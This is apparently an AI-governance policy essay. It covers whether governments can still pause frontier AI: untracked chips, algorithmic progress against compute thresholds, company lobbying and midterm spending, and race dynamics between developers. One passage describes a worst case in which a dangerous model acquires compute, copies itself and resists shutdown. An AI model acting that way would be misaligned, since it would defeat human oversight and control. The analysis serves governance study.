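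Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), favours a halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of earlier work by its governance team finds that only one path avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. On that path, humanity builds an "off switch" for AI development and then probably uses it for a long time. MIRI therefore benefits if people believe that a halt is still possible but soon won't be, which is roughly what Barnett concludes. Readers can follow the reasoning without sharing MIRI's aim, but the ratings below are Barnett's judgements rather than measurements.

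### Barnett's fifteen pathways

Barnett describes 15 ways governments could lose the option to restrain AI, five of them political, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Developers defeating the monitoring of chips |
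| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new methods, including longer inference | Training across scattered sites; failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Creating one; releasing one; releasing one that can run without people | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

In the paper, a model is "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause catastrophic harm, could substantially help to build another model that would, or could do either after someone modified it. Eight of the other 14 pathways could lead directly to someone creating such a model. They include losing track of chips, better algorithms, and states refusing inspections. Once the model exists, someone may release it, and it could do the research that a government had forbidden people to do.

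Because of these links, a loss rated "reversible" can still have lasting effects. A state that refuses inspections this year can accept them next year, but any dangerous model trained in the meantime will still exist.

### Untracked chips and scattered training

The number of chips that officials cannot find matters more than their share of the total. Smugglers leave few records, and governments may hide chips too. Barnett suggests that a state expecting a ban might stockpile chips or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. The paper cites a March 2026 case in which American prosecutors charged a technology company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. At 2025 prices, that sum would buy about 80,000 H100s, more than twice as many as a developer needs to complete 10^26 operations in 90 days.

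New chips would be much harder to track if a new manufacturing process made huge factories unnecessary. Barnett thinks this is unlikely to happen soon, because such processes have historically taken decades to mature.

Developers usually train a model in one place because the chips must constantly exchange data. Newer methods need less communication, so several sites can share the work. Frontier companies publish research on these methods, and in 2026 a smaller group reported training a model over the internet. That model had 72 billion weights, which is small by frontier standards. If this works for dangerous models, a developer could train one across many sites, each small enough to escape monitoring.

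Governments could respond by monitoring smaller sites, limiting the memory of unmonitored ones, or having internet providers look for suspicious traffic. Barnett warns that a competent adversary might evade the traffic checks, and watching smaller sites is more intrusive. But scattered training still takes a lot of chips, so it is a much greater threat to a government that has already lost track of where the chips are.

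Even a pause that everyone obeys can become harder to sustain if factories keep making chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) works through an example in which two leading powers stop improving their models but keep adding computing power. At first, the weaker power would need 12 months to secretly reach the stronger one's frozen level. After two years it would need only 5.74 months, which leaves its rival less time to detect the cheating and respond. In the example, voluntary cooperation requires at least 6.89 months of warning, so it can last only until month 18.9. Other assumptions would give other dates, but any long pause that permits chip production has this problem.

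### How fast better algorithms erode a threshold

A training threshold can also lose its effect without any cheating or extra chips, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

Suppose an ability takes C operations today, and the requirement falls by a factor of g every year. After t years it takes C/g^t operations. That equals the threshold T when

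t = ln(C/T) / ln(g).

The result depends heavily on g. Ho and colleagues (2024) studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from different tests on a common scale, gives a main estimate of sixfold. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher studied models from 2023 to 2025 and got either 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how he averaged the results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on some of the earlier estimates, reviews the evidence and gives a best guess of tenfold.

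| Estimate | g per year | Time to close a tenfold gap | Time to close a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 25 months | 50 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 15 months | 31 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 12 months | 24 months |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 10 months | 20 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 7 months | 13 months |

These numbers are all imprecise. Epoch AI's analysis gives an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold a year, so a tenfold gap might take anywhere from 7 to 40 months to close.

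### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because the threefold one covers only pretraining, while the higher ones include some of the gains from later training, such as teaching models to reason through problems. Companies have put much more effort into later training since 2023.

The estimates also rest on few data points. A common method is to choose a level of ability, find the models that reached it with the least computing, and draw a line through them over time. Scher's estimates of how fast the computing needed falls ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, depending on the level chosen. A critic objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were inflating the result. When Scher left both out, the weighted average dropped from about 60-fold to 44-fold a year, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic still thought the method unreliable,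 but forecast that the computing needed to match one Chinese model would fall about thirteenfold in a year.

Scher measured catch-up, which is how much less computing a follower needs to match an existing model. Followers know that the goal is reachable, and they can train on a stronger model's answers. The catch-up rate is therefore the right one for judging how soon others could reproduce an existing model. It may be too high for judging how soon someone could secretly build a model more dangerous than any that exists, because they would have no stronger model to learn from.

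A more basic objection is that g may not be constant across different amounts of computing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. According to Epoch AI's summary, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, much of the measured progress came from using a few good ideas in ever larger training runs, which a pause would stop. A later version of the paper's abstract concludes that progress for small models has been "far slower than previously assumed".

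This is encouraging for anyone who fears that people will soon train dangerous models on a handful of chips. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 operations, a millionth of the strict limit that Scher and colleagues propose. They also didn't test improvements in training data, which Epoch AI's author thinks may explain most of the recent gains.

The highest rates cannot last long. If g stayed at 60 for ten years, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would then take less than a second to train on a phone.

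Progress could also speed up if AI does more of the research. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The company said in its share prospectus that it might meet that definition imminently. Cotra thinks it already has, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain how to interpret that evidence. If the pace of algorithmic progress doubled, every time in the table would halve.

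### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took under 10^26 operations is relevant to C, the starting point of the calculation. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. If capable models already need less computing than outsiders assumed, a threshold will stop working sooner.

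Nobody outside the companies knows C for the strongest models. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. This is the highest estimate for any model, but about half of the notable models in the database have no estimate. Nesov supposes that Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods developed since would cut this to about 10^26.

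If that guess is right, training a model like Fable 5 takes 100 times the 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues propose as a limit. According to the table, their limit would prevent such training for about four years at the slowest rate and just over one year at the fastest. A limit of 10^26 operations would already be too high to prevent it.

Governments could gain time by restricting research. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would require this. That fits the faster estimates, but under the slowest estimate, a tenfold margin of safety would last about two years even if research were not restricted.

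As backslashN describes it, Plan A, a proposed international agreement, would publish new training methods on the assumption that officials monitored every site large enough to use them. If much smaller sites can use these methods, publication would help developers nobody is monitoring. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan's designers had assumed, and that the pause therefore could not last as long.

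### Models that nobody can prove deleted

Better algorithms gradually weaken a training compute threshold, but the threshold could become inadequate as soon as someone creates one dangerous model. Officials would then have to control who runs that model as well as who trains the next one.

Ordering the developer to delete the model would not guarantee that every copy was gone. Training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves more along the way. A thief might have taken one, and the developer could keep one much more easily. Barnett argues that even if the developer had deleted every copy, it might be unable to prove this to another country. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and recommends, at a minimum, monitoring what the developer runs and watching for stolen weights.

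Barnett rates both creating and releasing such a model as almost impossible to reverse, but release would leave officials worse off. Officials might stop the weights from spreading further if the developer had shared them with a few partners, but if thousands of strangers had downloaded them, officials would have to monitor anyone with a few suitable chips. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

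Barnett's worst case is a dangerous model that can obtain computing power, copy itself to new machines and resist shutdown. Barnett cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on extreme countermeasures such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even these might fail, for example because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

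The inability to prove that a model has been deleted is a bigger obstacle to enforcing a pause between countries than within one. A government can keep inspecting a company on its own territory and threaten its executives with prison, but it has no such power over a rival state's military laboratory.

The number of chips still matters after a model exists. Running one copy takes only a few chips, but running enough copies to do a large laboratory's research takes a great many, and officials could look for those. The need for so many chips is a good reason to doubt that a stolen model would quickly build its own successor. It is much less reassuring about advice on making a biological weapon, because one copy might be enough to provide that.

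Barnett treats existing models as safe enough to keep running. But a model also counts as dangerous if it can substantially help to build a directly harmful one, and if Cotra is right about Anthropic, the company's current models may be close to that point. By Barnett's reasoning, governments should then already be monitoring how Anthropic uses them. Restraint would be harder in that case, but a government could still attempt it because Anthropic has not published the models' weights.

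Open-weight models trail the frontier by some months, so officials have a chance to see a dangerous ability in a closed model before it appears in one that anyone can download. The delay helps only if they learn of the ability promptly and have the power to block the release of open weights. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 already had the ability that alarmed officials about Fable, so they had no time left to act.

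### Lower thresholds and rules on companies

A regulator could keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, but each reduction would require a more intrusive search for training sites and cover more harmless work. Barnett thinks limits on computing would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is also becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, could outperform many frontier models at coding, but it almost certainly used too little compute for California's proposed law to cover it. Regulators would also have to decide what compute to count when a developer uses one model to write training material for another, restarts a failed run, or lets a model keep learning after release. If states decided this differently, one state's law might cover a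 model that another's did not, and companies would have a reason to stay just under the compute threshold.

They propose applying the law to companies instead, for example to any that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. Such a rule would work well as a guardrail because it doesn't depend on how a model gained its abilities. It wouldn't be enough to enforce a pause, because better algorithms eventually let a small developer do what only a large one could do before. Rules on companies could stop the large ones, which will probably create a dangerous model first, but a government would still need to monitor chips to stop everyone else.

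Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, also recommended that regulators monitor data, inference and new algorithms as well as training compute, partly because of evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits. That worry now looks premature. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The advice is still sound because models also gain a lot from training after pretraining.

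Frontier companies' spending is the best evidence that computing power still matters. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If each chip rents for $2 to $3 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations on H100s would cost about $140 million to $210 million, or around 2% of that quarter's spending. Most of the rest must go to other things, such as experiments, larger training runs and serving customers. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

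A government could limit the total computing power a company uses for research rather than rely on a limit for each training run. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes rationing the compute that companies use to make models more capable. It would leave compute for safety work and for serving customers, and would count doubtful cases as capabilities work. This approach would directly limit work on better algorithms, because researchers need compute to discover and test them. But officials would need information from inside the company to tell one kind of work from another, and the limit would not bind developers they didn't know about.

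### No visible point of no return

Barnett argues that governments may not notice when they lose the ability to enforce a pause. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would make a pause unenforceable, or what a new model will be able to do until someone trains it. Researchers also have no reliable way to tell whether a model could build a dangerous successor by itself.

Barnett therefore wants governments to act early, for example by requiring next-generation chips to confirm their location in order to work. They could also restrict chip purchases by small buyers, who would rent computing power from large data centres instead.

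A limit that no one can see is a reason for caution at any date, but it does not show how much to give up now. Someone could have used the same argument in 2019 to justify restrictions that would have achieved little.

The lack of a visible limit is also a problem for people who say it is already too late, because they cannot point to the moment when governments lost control. Barnett rates five pathways as almost impossible to reverse. Two of them, better algorithms and the use of more computing when models run, are clearly under way. The other three require a catastrophically dangerous model, and the paper assumes none existed when Barnett wrote it.

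Delay still makes a pause harder to enforce. Most of the powers in the SAFE AI Act, the draft bill that would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, would start 18 months after enactment. Epoch AI's best guess is that the computing needed for any given ability falls tenfold a year, which would mean a drop of about thirtyfold in that time.

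## Economic dependence on AI companies and their political influence

Delay makes a pause harder to enforce, so it matters why governments with the power to act so often hold back. Pessimists usually answer that AI companies stop them, by persuading officials, turning regulation to their own advantage, or being so important to the economy that officials leave them alone. The evidence and the remedy are different for each of these, although people tend to call them all "lobbying" or "capture".

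### Lobbying, capture and structural power

Lobbying means trying to persuade officials through meetings, draft clauses, advertising or election spending. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated corporate takeovers. In all four countries, managers of large companies got the rules they wanted, often despite substantial political opposition, according to the book review *Quiet politics* (2011). In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper attributes this to the managers' skill at lobbying and legislators' deference to them, "not campaign donations".

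The idea of regulatory capture goes back to the economist George Stigler. He argued in his 1971 article, *The theory of economic regulation*, that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry may want subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products, or help fixing prices. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

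Stigler's best example of regulatory capture is a rule in Texas and Louisiana in the early 1930s that let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. A heavy truck does the same damage to the road either way, but only a truck that runs between stations competes with the railway. Capture shows in distinctions like this one, which serve an established company's interests and have little to do with the harm.

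Companies can have structural power over a government without any contact with officials. In a 1982 article, "The Market as Prison", the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that many reforms automatically bring their own punishment. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) explains that a government cannot compel people to invest or hire, so a reform that makes business less profitable can lead to unemployment and lost investment even if nobody intends them as punishment. Politicians who foresee this may never propose the reform.

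| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Officials change a draft after companies object, and adopt their wording or reasons | Companies lose on points they fought hard for |
| Capture | A rule burdens challengers or rival products more than their danger warrants | The heaviest duties fall on the leading companies |
| Structural power | Officials hold back unprompted, citing investment, jobs or share prices | Officials act against a company the economy needs and accept the cost |

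Companies' structural power has limits because they also need the state. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes how Hungary's government imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks after the financial crisis but kept its deals with German carmakers. Both industries were large and foreign, but Hungary's growth relied on making cars. For AI, the question is therefore how much a country would lose from a particular measure, and the size of the companies alone does not determine that.

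### How much the economy depends on AI

The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock-market boom. For comparison, US output fell by about 4% in the recession of 2007 to 2009. Furman's figure is low partly because companies spend most of the money on imports, so foreign suppliers would bear much of the loss if construction stopped.

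A pause in frontier AI development could also hurt people outside the industry by lowering share prices. Roughly six in ten American adults own shares, and the chipmaker Nvidia made up about 8% of the S&P 500 in October 2025, when it became the first company worth $5 trillion. A country can evidently survive a collapse in technology shares, since the S&P 500 lost nearly half its value between 2000 and 2002, after the dot-com boom ended, and the recession was mild. But a president who ordered a pause would be blamed for any collapse that followed, because it would appear to result from a government decision, as the dot-com collapse did not.

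Long-term contracts add to the risk. Many of Anthropic's recent compute agreements, worth up to $517 billion, run for years, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. They argue that investors have bet on speed and will not let the companies slow down. A company that could not train new models would still owe most of that money, and if it failed to pay, its suppliers and their lenders would lose money too. The chips could still earn money by running existing models, though probably less than investors had expected.

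A large user base is less of an obstacle to pausing AI training than to shutting down existing models. OpenAI said in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, who would notice at once if a government switched its models off. If only training stopped, they would keep the models they already use, and people rarely campaign for improvements they have not yet seen.

Governments are also customers of AI companies. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which suggests that it relied on them but expected to manage without them. It could switch because rival developers had accepted its terms. Competition therefore weakens each company's influence over the state, but it would not help a government that wanted to restrain every developer at once. Being a customer also gives the state some influence. Ramos notes in *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI*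 that public purchasing is roughly 13% of GDP in OECD countries, and that governments can write safety tests into their contracts.

The June order against Fable is the best evidence of how these pressures work in practice. Structural power did not stop the Commerce Department from taking down a leading company's newest product. But if Rozenshtein is right that officials wanted a quick settlement to protect confidence in the industry, that power affected how long they were willing to keep the order in place. This suggests that governments can still impose guardrails and short stops but would struggle to sustain a pause for years.

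### Whether the companies could leave

In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin (2026) warns that a laboratory that found supervision intolerable "could relocate, distribute, or open-source". Koonin argues that banks cannot do this because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. The paper does not examine what an AI company would have to move.

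| What would move | Shortest plausible time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Minutes | Export controls |
| Legal headquarters | Months | Little practical effect if staff and chips stay behind |
| Researchers | Months | Visas, families and rival employers at home |
| Chips | Weeks to ship | Export licences, and a powered building to put them in |
| Data centres | Cannot move; about four months for a replacement at the very fastest, usually years | Electricity, construction and new chips |
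| American customers | Cannot move | The US government can restrict sales to them |

The weights are the easiest thing to move abroad, since one terabyte takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. But sending them abroad is also the clearest kind of export, so the government would have a much stronger legal case for stopping it than it had for cutting off Fable's users.

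Computing power is harder to replace. In 2024 xAI said it had put 100,000 H100s into a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days, which was extraordinarily fast. At the speeds assumed earlier, that many chips would need another 29 days to complete 10^26 operations. A company with a suitable building, enough electricity and a ready supply of chips might therefore finish a large training run abroad about five months after leaving. A company without these would need years. The chips would almost certainly require an American export licence.

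A company that already had foreign data centres could move abroad faster. In May 2025 OpenAI announced plans for a one-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which could eventually handle very large training runs. The US government can set conditions in advance through its licences for the chips, but it would have less control over chips already installed in a country that had decided to shelter the company.

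Publishing the weights would be quicker than moving and impossible to undo. It would also give away the product the company sells, so a company is unlikely to do it just to escape an audit. The risk is still a good reason for a government to control the weights before announcing anything harsher than an audit.

The threat to leave is therefore weak against the United States in the short run, and stronger against governments that are trying to attract investment. Ramos writes that policymakers are reluctant to impose rules that might drive AI companies away, and that press coverage of the 2025 AI summit in Paris centred on the investments France had secured. France hopes to gain a frontier training industry on the American scale, which it does not yet have. Common rules would weaken the threat, because a company gains less from moving to a country with the same law. Lancieri (2025), in *AI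 regulation*, thinks competition over AI may lead groups of countries with similar interests to seek such rules, but expects differing interests to hinder agreement and push countries towards isolationism.

### Spending in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write the laws through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

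The rival Public First network wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported in March that Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million. The group's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) shows that it had $51.1 million in hand at the end of that month. AI super PACs of every kind ultimately spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress.

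More than a quarter of that went to one Democratic primary in New York, where Assemblymember Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, was running for the House. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a friendlier nominee.

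The networks then largely withdrew from close contests. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. White (2026) traced the main networks in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, but other AI groups also spent money.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), mostly linked to Leading the Future | Graham lost |
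| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) from the same group | Collins lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary from Leading the Future; $612,000 against Buckhout later from Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules | Buckhout lost |
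| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) from Public First | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary from Public First | Marques lost the general election |

Many headlines combined AI money with the much larger sums from cryptocurrency companies. White counted $74.7 million from both industries on the losing side of competitive races, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money in a single Ohio race, so the total is weak evidence about the effect of AI money.

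These results also don't show how many votes AI changed, because Democrats won control of Congress and every losing candidate in the table whom AI groups had backed was a Republican. The losers included Public First's choice in Alabama and Leading the Future's in South Carolina. There is still some evidence of a backlash. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped to shape key races, and Graham's opponent had been calling her "Data Center Darline".

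White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the super PACs did well in safe seats. A donation to someone who was going to win anyway may still buy access or goodwill, so the lost races do not prove that the money bought nothing. But the super PACs' larger purpose is to frighten politicians who might support regulation, and that has become harder. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

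### What the public wants

In a September poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) gives the results and the full questionnaire.

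That shows public support for slowing down, but not clearly for a halt. People who find the pace too fast may want anything from another month of testing to a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances. Neither poll is evidence that people would accept a pause once they had lost something because of it.

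A poll about AI also cannot show how much AI matters to voters compared with prices or health care. Votes are better evidence. In November voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and some were presumably turning down jobs and tax revenue. But people oppose data centres for many reasons, including electricity bills. A voter who wants no data centre nearby may have no opinion about AI training elsewhere.

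### Whether prominence has weakened the companies

Culpepper's theory predicts that companies get their way most easily in "quiet politics", where voters pay little attention. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes the line "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how important an issue is to the average voter compared with other political issues. When an issue becomes prominent, politicians can win votes by learning about it and journalists have reason to master the details, so companies lose the advantage of being the only experts.

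AI became a much more prominent issue in September 2026, after the break-in by OpenAI's agents, a high-profile resignation and Amodei's call to slow down. If Culpepper is right, the companies should have started to lose on questions where they used to win.

Their record on preemption fits the prediction. Leading the Future's main goal is a single national law that overrides state laws, and the draft bill from June would have achieved much of that. By December, the three leading proposals in Congress all left stronger state laws in place. But preemption's decline began before September. The Senate voted overwhelmingly against a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and the preemption clause of July 2026 was already narrower.

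The companies have also stopped taking a common position on regulation. Culpepper observed in 2021 that noisy politics can let a government play companies off against one another. After the financial crisis, once it became clear that Britain would impose harsh reforms on its large banks, each bank fought for terms that suited its own structure. American officials have a similar opportunity because AI companies are funding both sides of the argument over regulation.

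However, Congress has passed no binding law since September, and the commitment that companies signed at the White House that month was voluntary. A Dutch committee produced a similar voluntary agreement in 1997, when managers and investors agreed on forty recommendations for corporate governance. Dutch companies essentially ignored them. Culpepper does not consider this a failure for the managers, because the exercise left their takeover defences intact. The Dutch case was quiet politics, conducted with little public attention, whereas the public was watching when companies signed the White House commitment.

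Three months may be too short for a fair test. Culpepper cites the Enron scandal as a case where public anger made the usual methods of influence ineffective, and even then Congress took almost eight months after Enron's bankruptcy to pass its accounting law. The same interval from mid-September ends in May 2027. If AI is still prominent then and Congress has passed nothing the companies dislike, the theory will look much weaker. President Trump's opposition complicates the test because he gives competition with China as his reason and could block a law even if the companies had lost all their influence.

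A law might also leave the important choices to be made later, with less public attention. Few voters will follow an argument about how to count the compute in a restarted training run, or which test shows that a model can build a weapon. Officials are most likely to defer to the companies on these questions, so anyone who wants the law to work would have to keep watching after it passes.

### Companies and staff who ask for rules

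By the end of November, the leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI had called for limits on the whole industry, which complicates the claim that AI companies block regulation. Some of their employees have gone further. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both companies and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment stress-testing, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

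Stigler's readers will suspect that large companies have another motive for supporting regulation, since rules can cost small competitors more, even when the rules do some good. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's examples: large drug companies can afford required trials far more easily than small innovators can, and many small banks closed or sold themselves after the Dodd-Frank Act. David Sacks made the same argument about Amodei's proposals. The argument doesn't require anyone to be lying, since an executive can sincerely want a rule that also helps the company.

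Judged by their effects, California's and New York's laws burden the leading developers and spare nearly everyone else, because most of their duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. The Texas truck rule did the reverse. Stigler expected small firms to have more influence in politics than in the market. For example, when the US government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest got 3.8%.

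Mandatory approval before every release and a ban on publishing model weights both deserve more suspicion. Mandatory approval would resemble the licences that Stigler studied. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline industry, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Anthropic and OpenAI would profit from a ban on publishing weights, because open-weight models compete with the models they sell. Officials also have a genuine safety reason for a ban, because nobody can recall published weights. They could separate the safety motive from the commercial one by banning only the release of weights that tests show to be dangerous, and by letting people who don't work for a competitor run the tests.

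The industry's spending does not fit the capture explanation very well either. If its leaders thought regulation would protect them, Brockman would have had little reason to help fund a network that favors less regulation. He has since joined Altman in proposing limits on how capable models may become. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI wants a single set of national limits and no stricter state laws. Coxon's resignation is even harder to explain as an attempt to gain commercial advantage.

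OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, and the governor vetoed it, but California passed a milder law a year later. New York's RAISE Act also became law only in a weakened form. Companies that had wanted no state rules still got some, but without the strongest provisions. This looks more like successful lobbying than capture, though a governor can reach the same view as a company independently.

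Future lobbying may be harder to trace. Barnett expects companies to use their own models to sway the public, and cites an AI company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics.

### Whether caution reflects the costs of regulation

Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, explains government inaction without invoking corporate influence. Restraint on nuclear weapons was politically sustainable because their main use is mass destruction, but AI helps doctors diagnose disease, farmers raise yields and programmers write software. Koonin argues that these groups are too broad and too vocal for any administration to hold back development indefinitely. If that is right, a government that declines to impose a pause may simply be representing its voters.

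This explanation and Lindblom's both predict that officials will hold back without any pressure from lobbyists, but they differ on what would change officials' minds. A government worried about patients and farmers should be more willing to accept a pause if existing models keep running, while one worried about investors would resist that pause almost as strongly as one that shut those models down, because share prices depend on models that do not exist yet. Nobody has asked Congress to consider a pause on those terms.

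Koonin also expects public resistance to AI to do little to help anyone seeking a pause, because people object to how others use AI and to its energy use, rather than to American leadership in developing it. Most respondents to the September poll thought AI development was moving too fast, which is some evidence against this. Yet many of them also named jobs among their main worries, and a halt to training would not stop employers from replacing workers with the models they already have.

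Koonin's argument is strongest against a long pause. Each year of a pause would delay treatments and other benefits, and the people waiting for them would have good reason to complain. The argument is much weaker against guardrails, some of which Koonin supports. The paper recommends that laboratories keep detailed records of their models' abilities and safety tests for a government body to inspect. Koonin also sees merit in supervisors who can require a company to reduce a danger before it becomes a public crisis.

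## Rival companies and rival states

Fear of rivals gives governments another reason not to regulate or pause frontier AI development. Stopping alone could lose a company its customers or a country its lead. Whether a pause is possible therefore depends on whether anyone can make all the rivals stop together. The US government has authority over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but not over China's DeepSeek.

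### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to them, in arbitrary units, with A's value first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to race or pause. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

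A government can change the outcome by penalising whoever races. With a penalty of p, racing is worth 4 − p against a developer that pauses and 1 − p against one that races. Once p is greater than 1, each developer does better by pausing, whatever the other does, and neither has to trust the other. But if B is in another country, the government can penalise only A, so A pauses and gets 0 while B races and gets 4. "No one can stop alone" fairly describes both cases, but a state can solve the problem among companies it governs.

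The penalty may have to be larger for a developer that is behind, because a joint pause keeps it in second place. If the pause is worth only 2 to that developer, it will race against a paused leader unless the penalty is greater than 2.

The game also changes if racing endangers the racer. Suppose that if at least one developer races, both face an expected harm of 2. Racing alone is then worth 2 to the racer and −2 to the one that paused, and if both race, each gets −1. Pausing together is still worth 3 to each. A now does better to pause if B pauses (3 rather than 2), but still does better to race if B races (−1 rather than −2). Either a joint pause or a joint race can last, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

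If the expected harm is h, A should pause when it thinks the chance that B will pause is greater than 1/h. That threshold is 50% when h is 2 and 10% when h is 10. If h is below 1, A should always race. These choices depend on the danger each side believes in. If B thinks the danger is imaginary, B will race. A, knowing this, will race too, even if A believes the danger is real.

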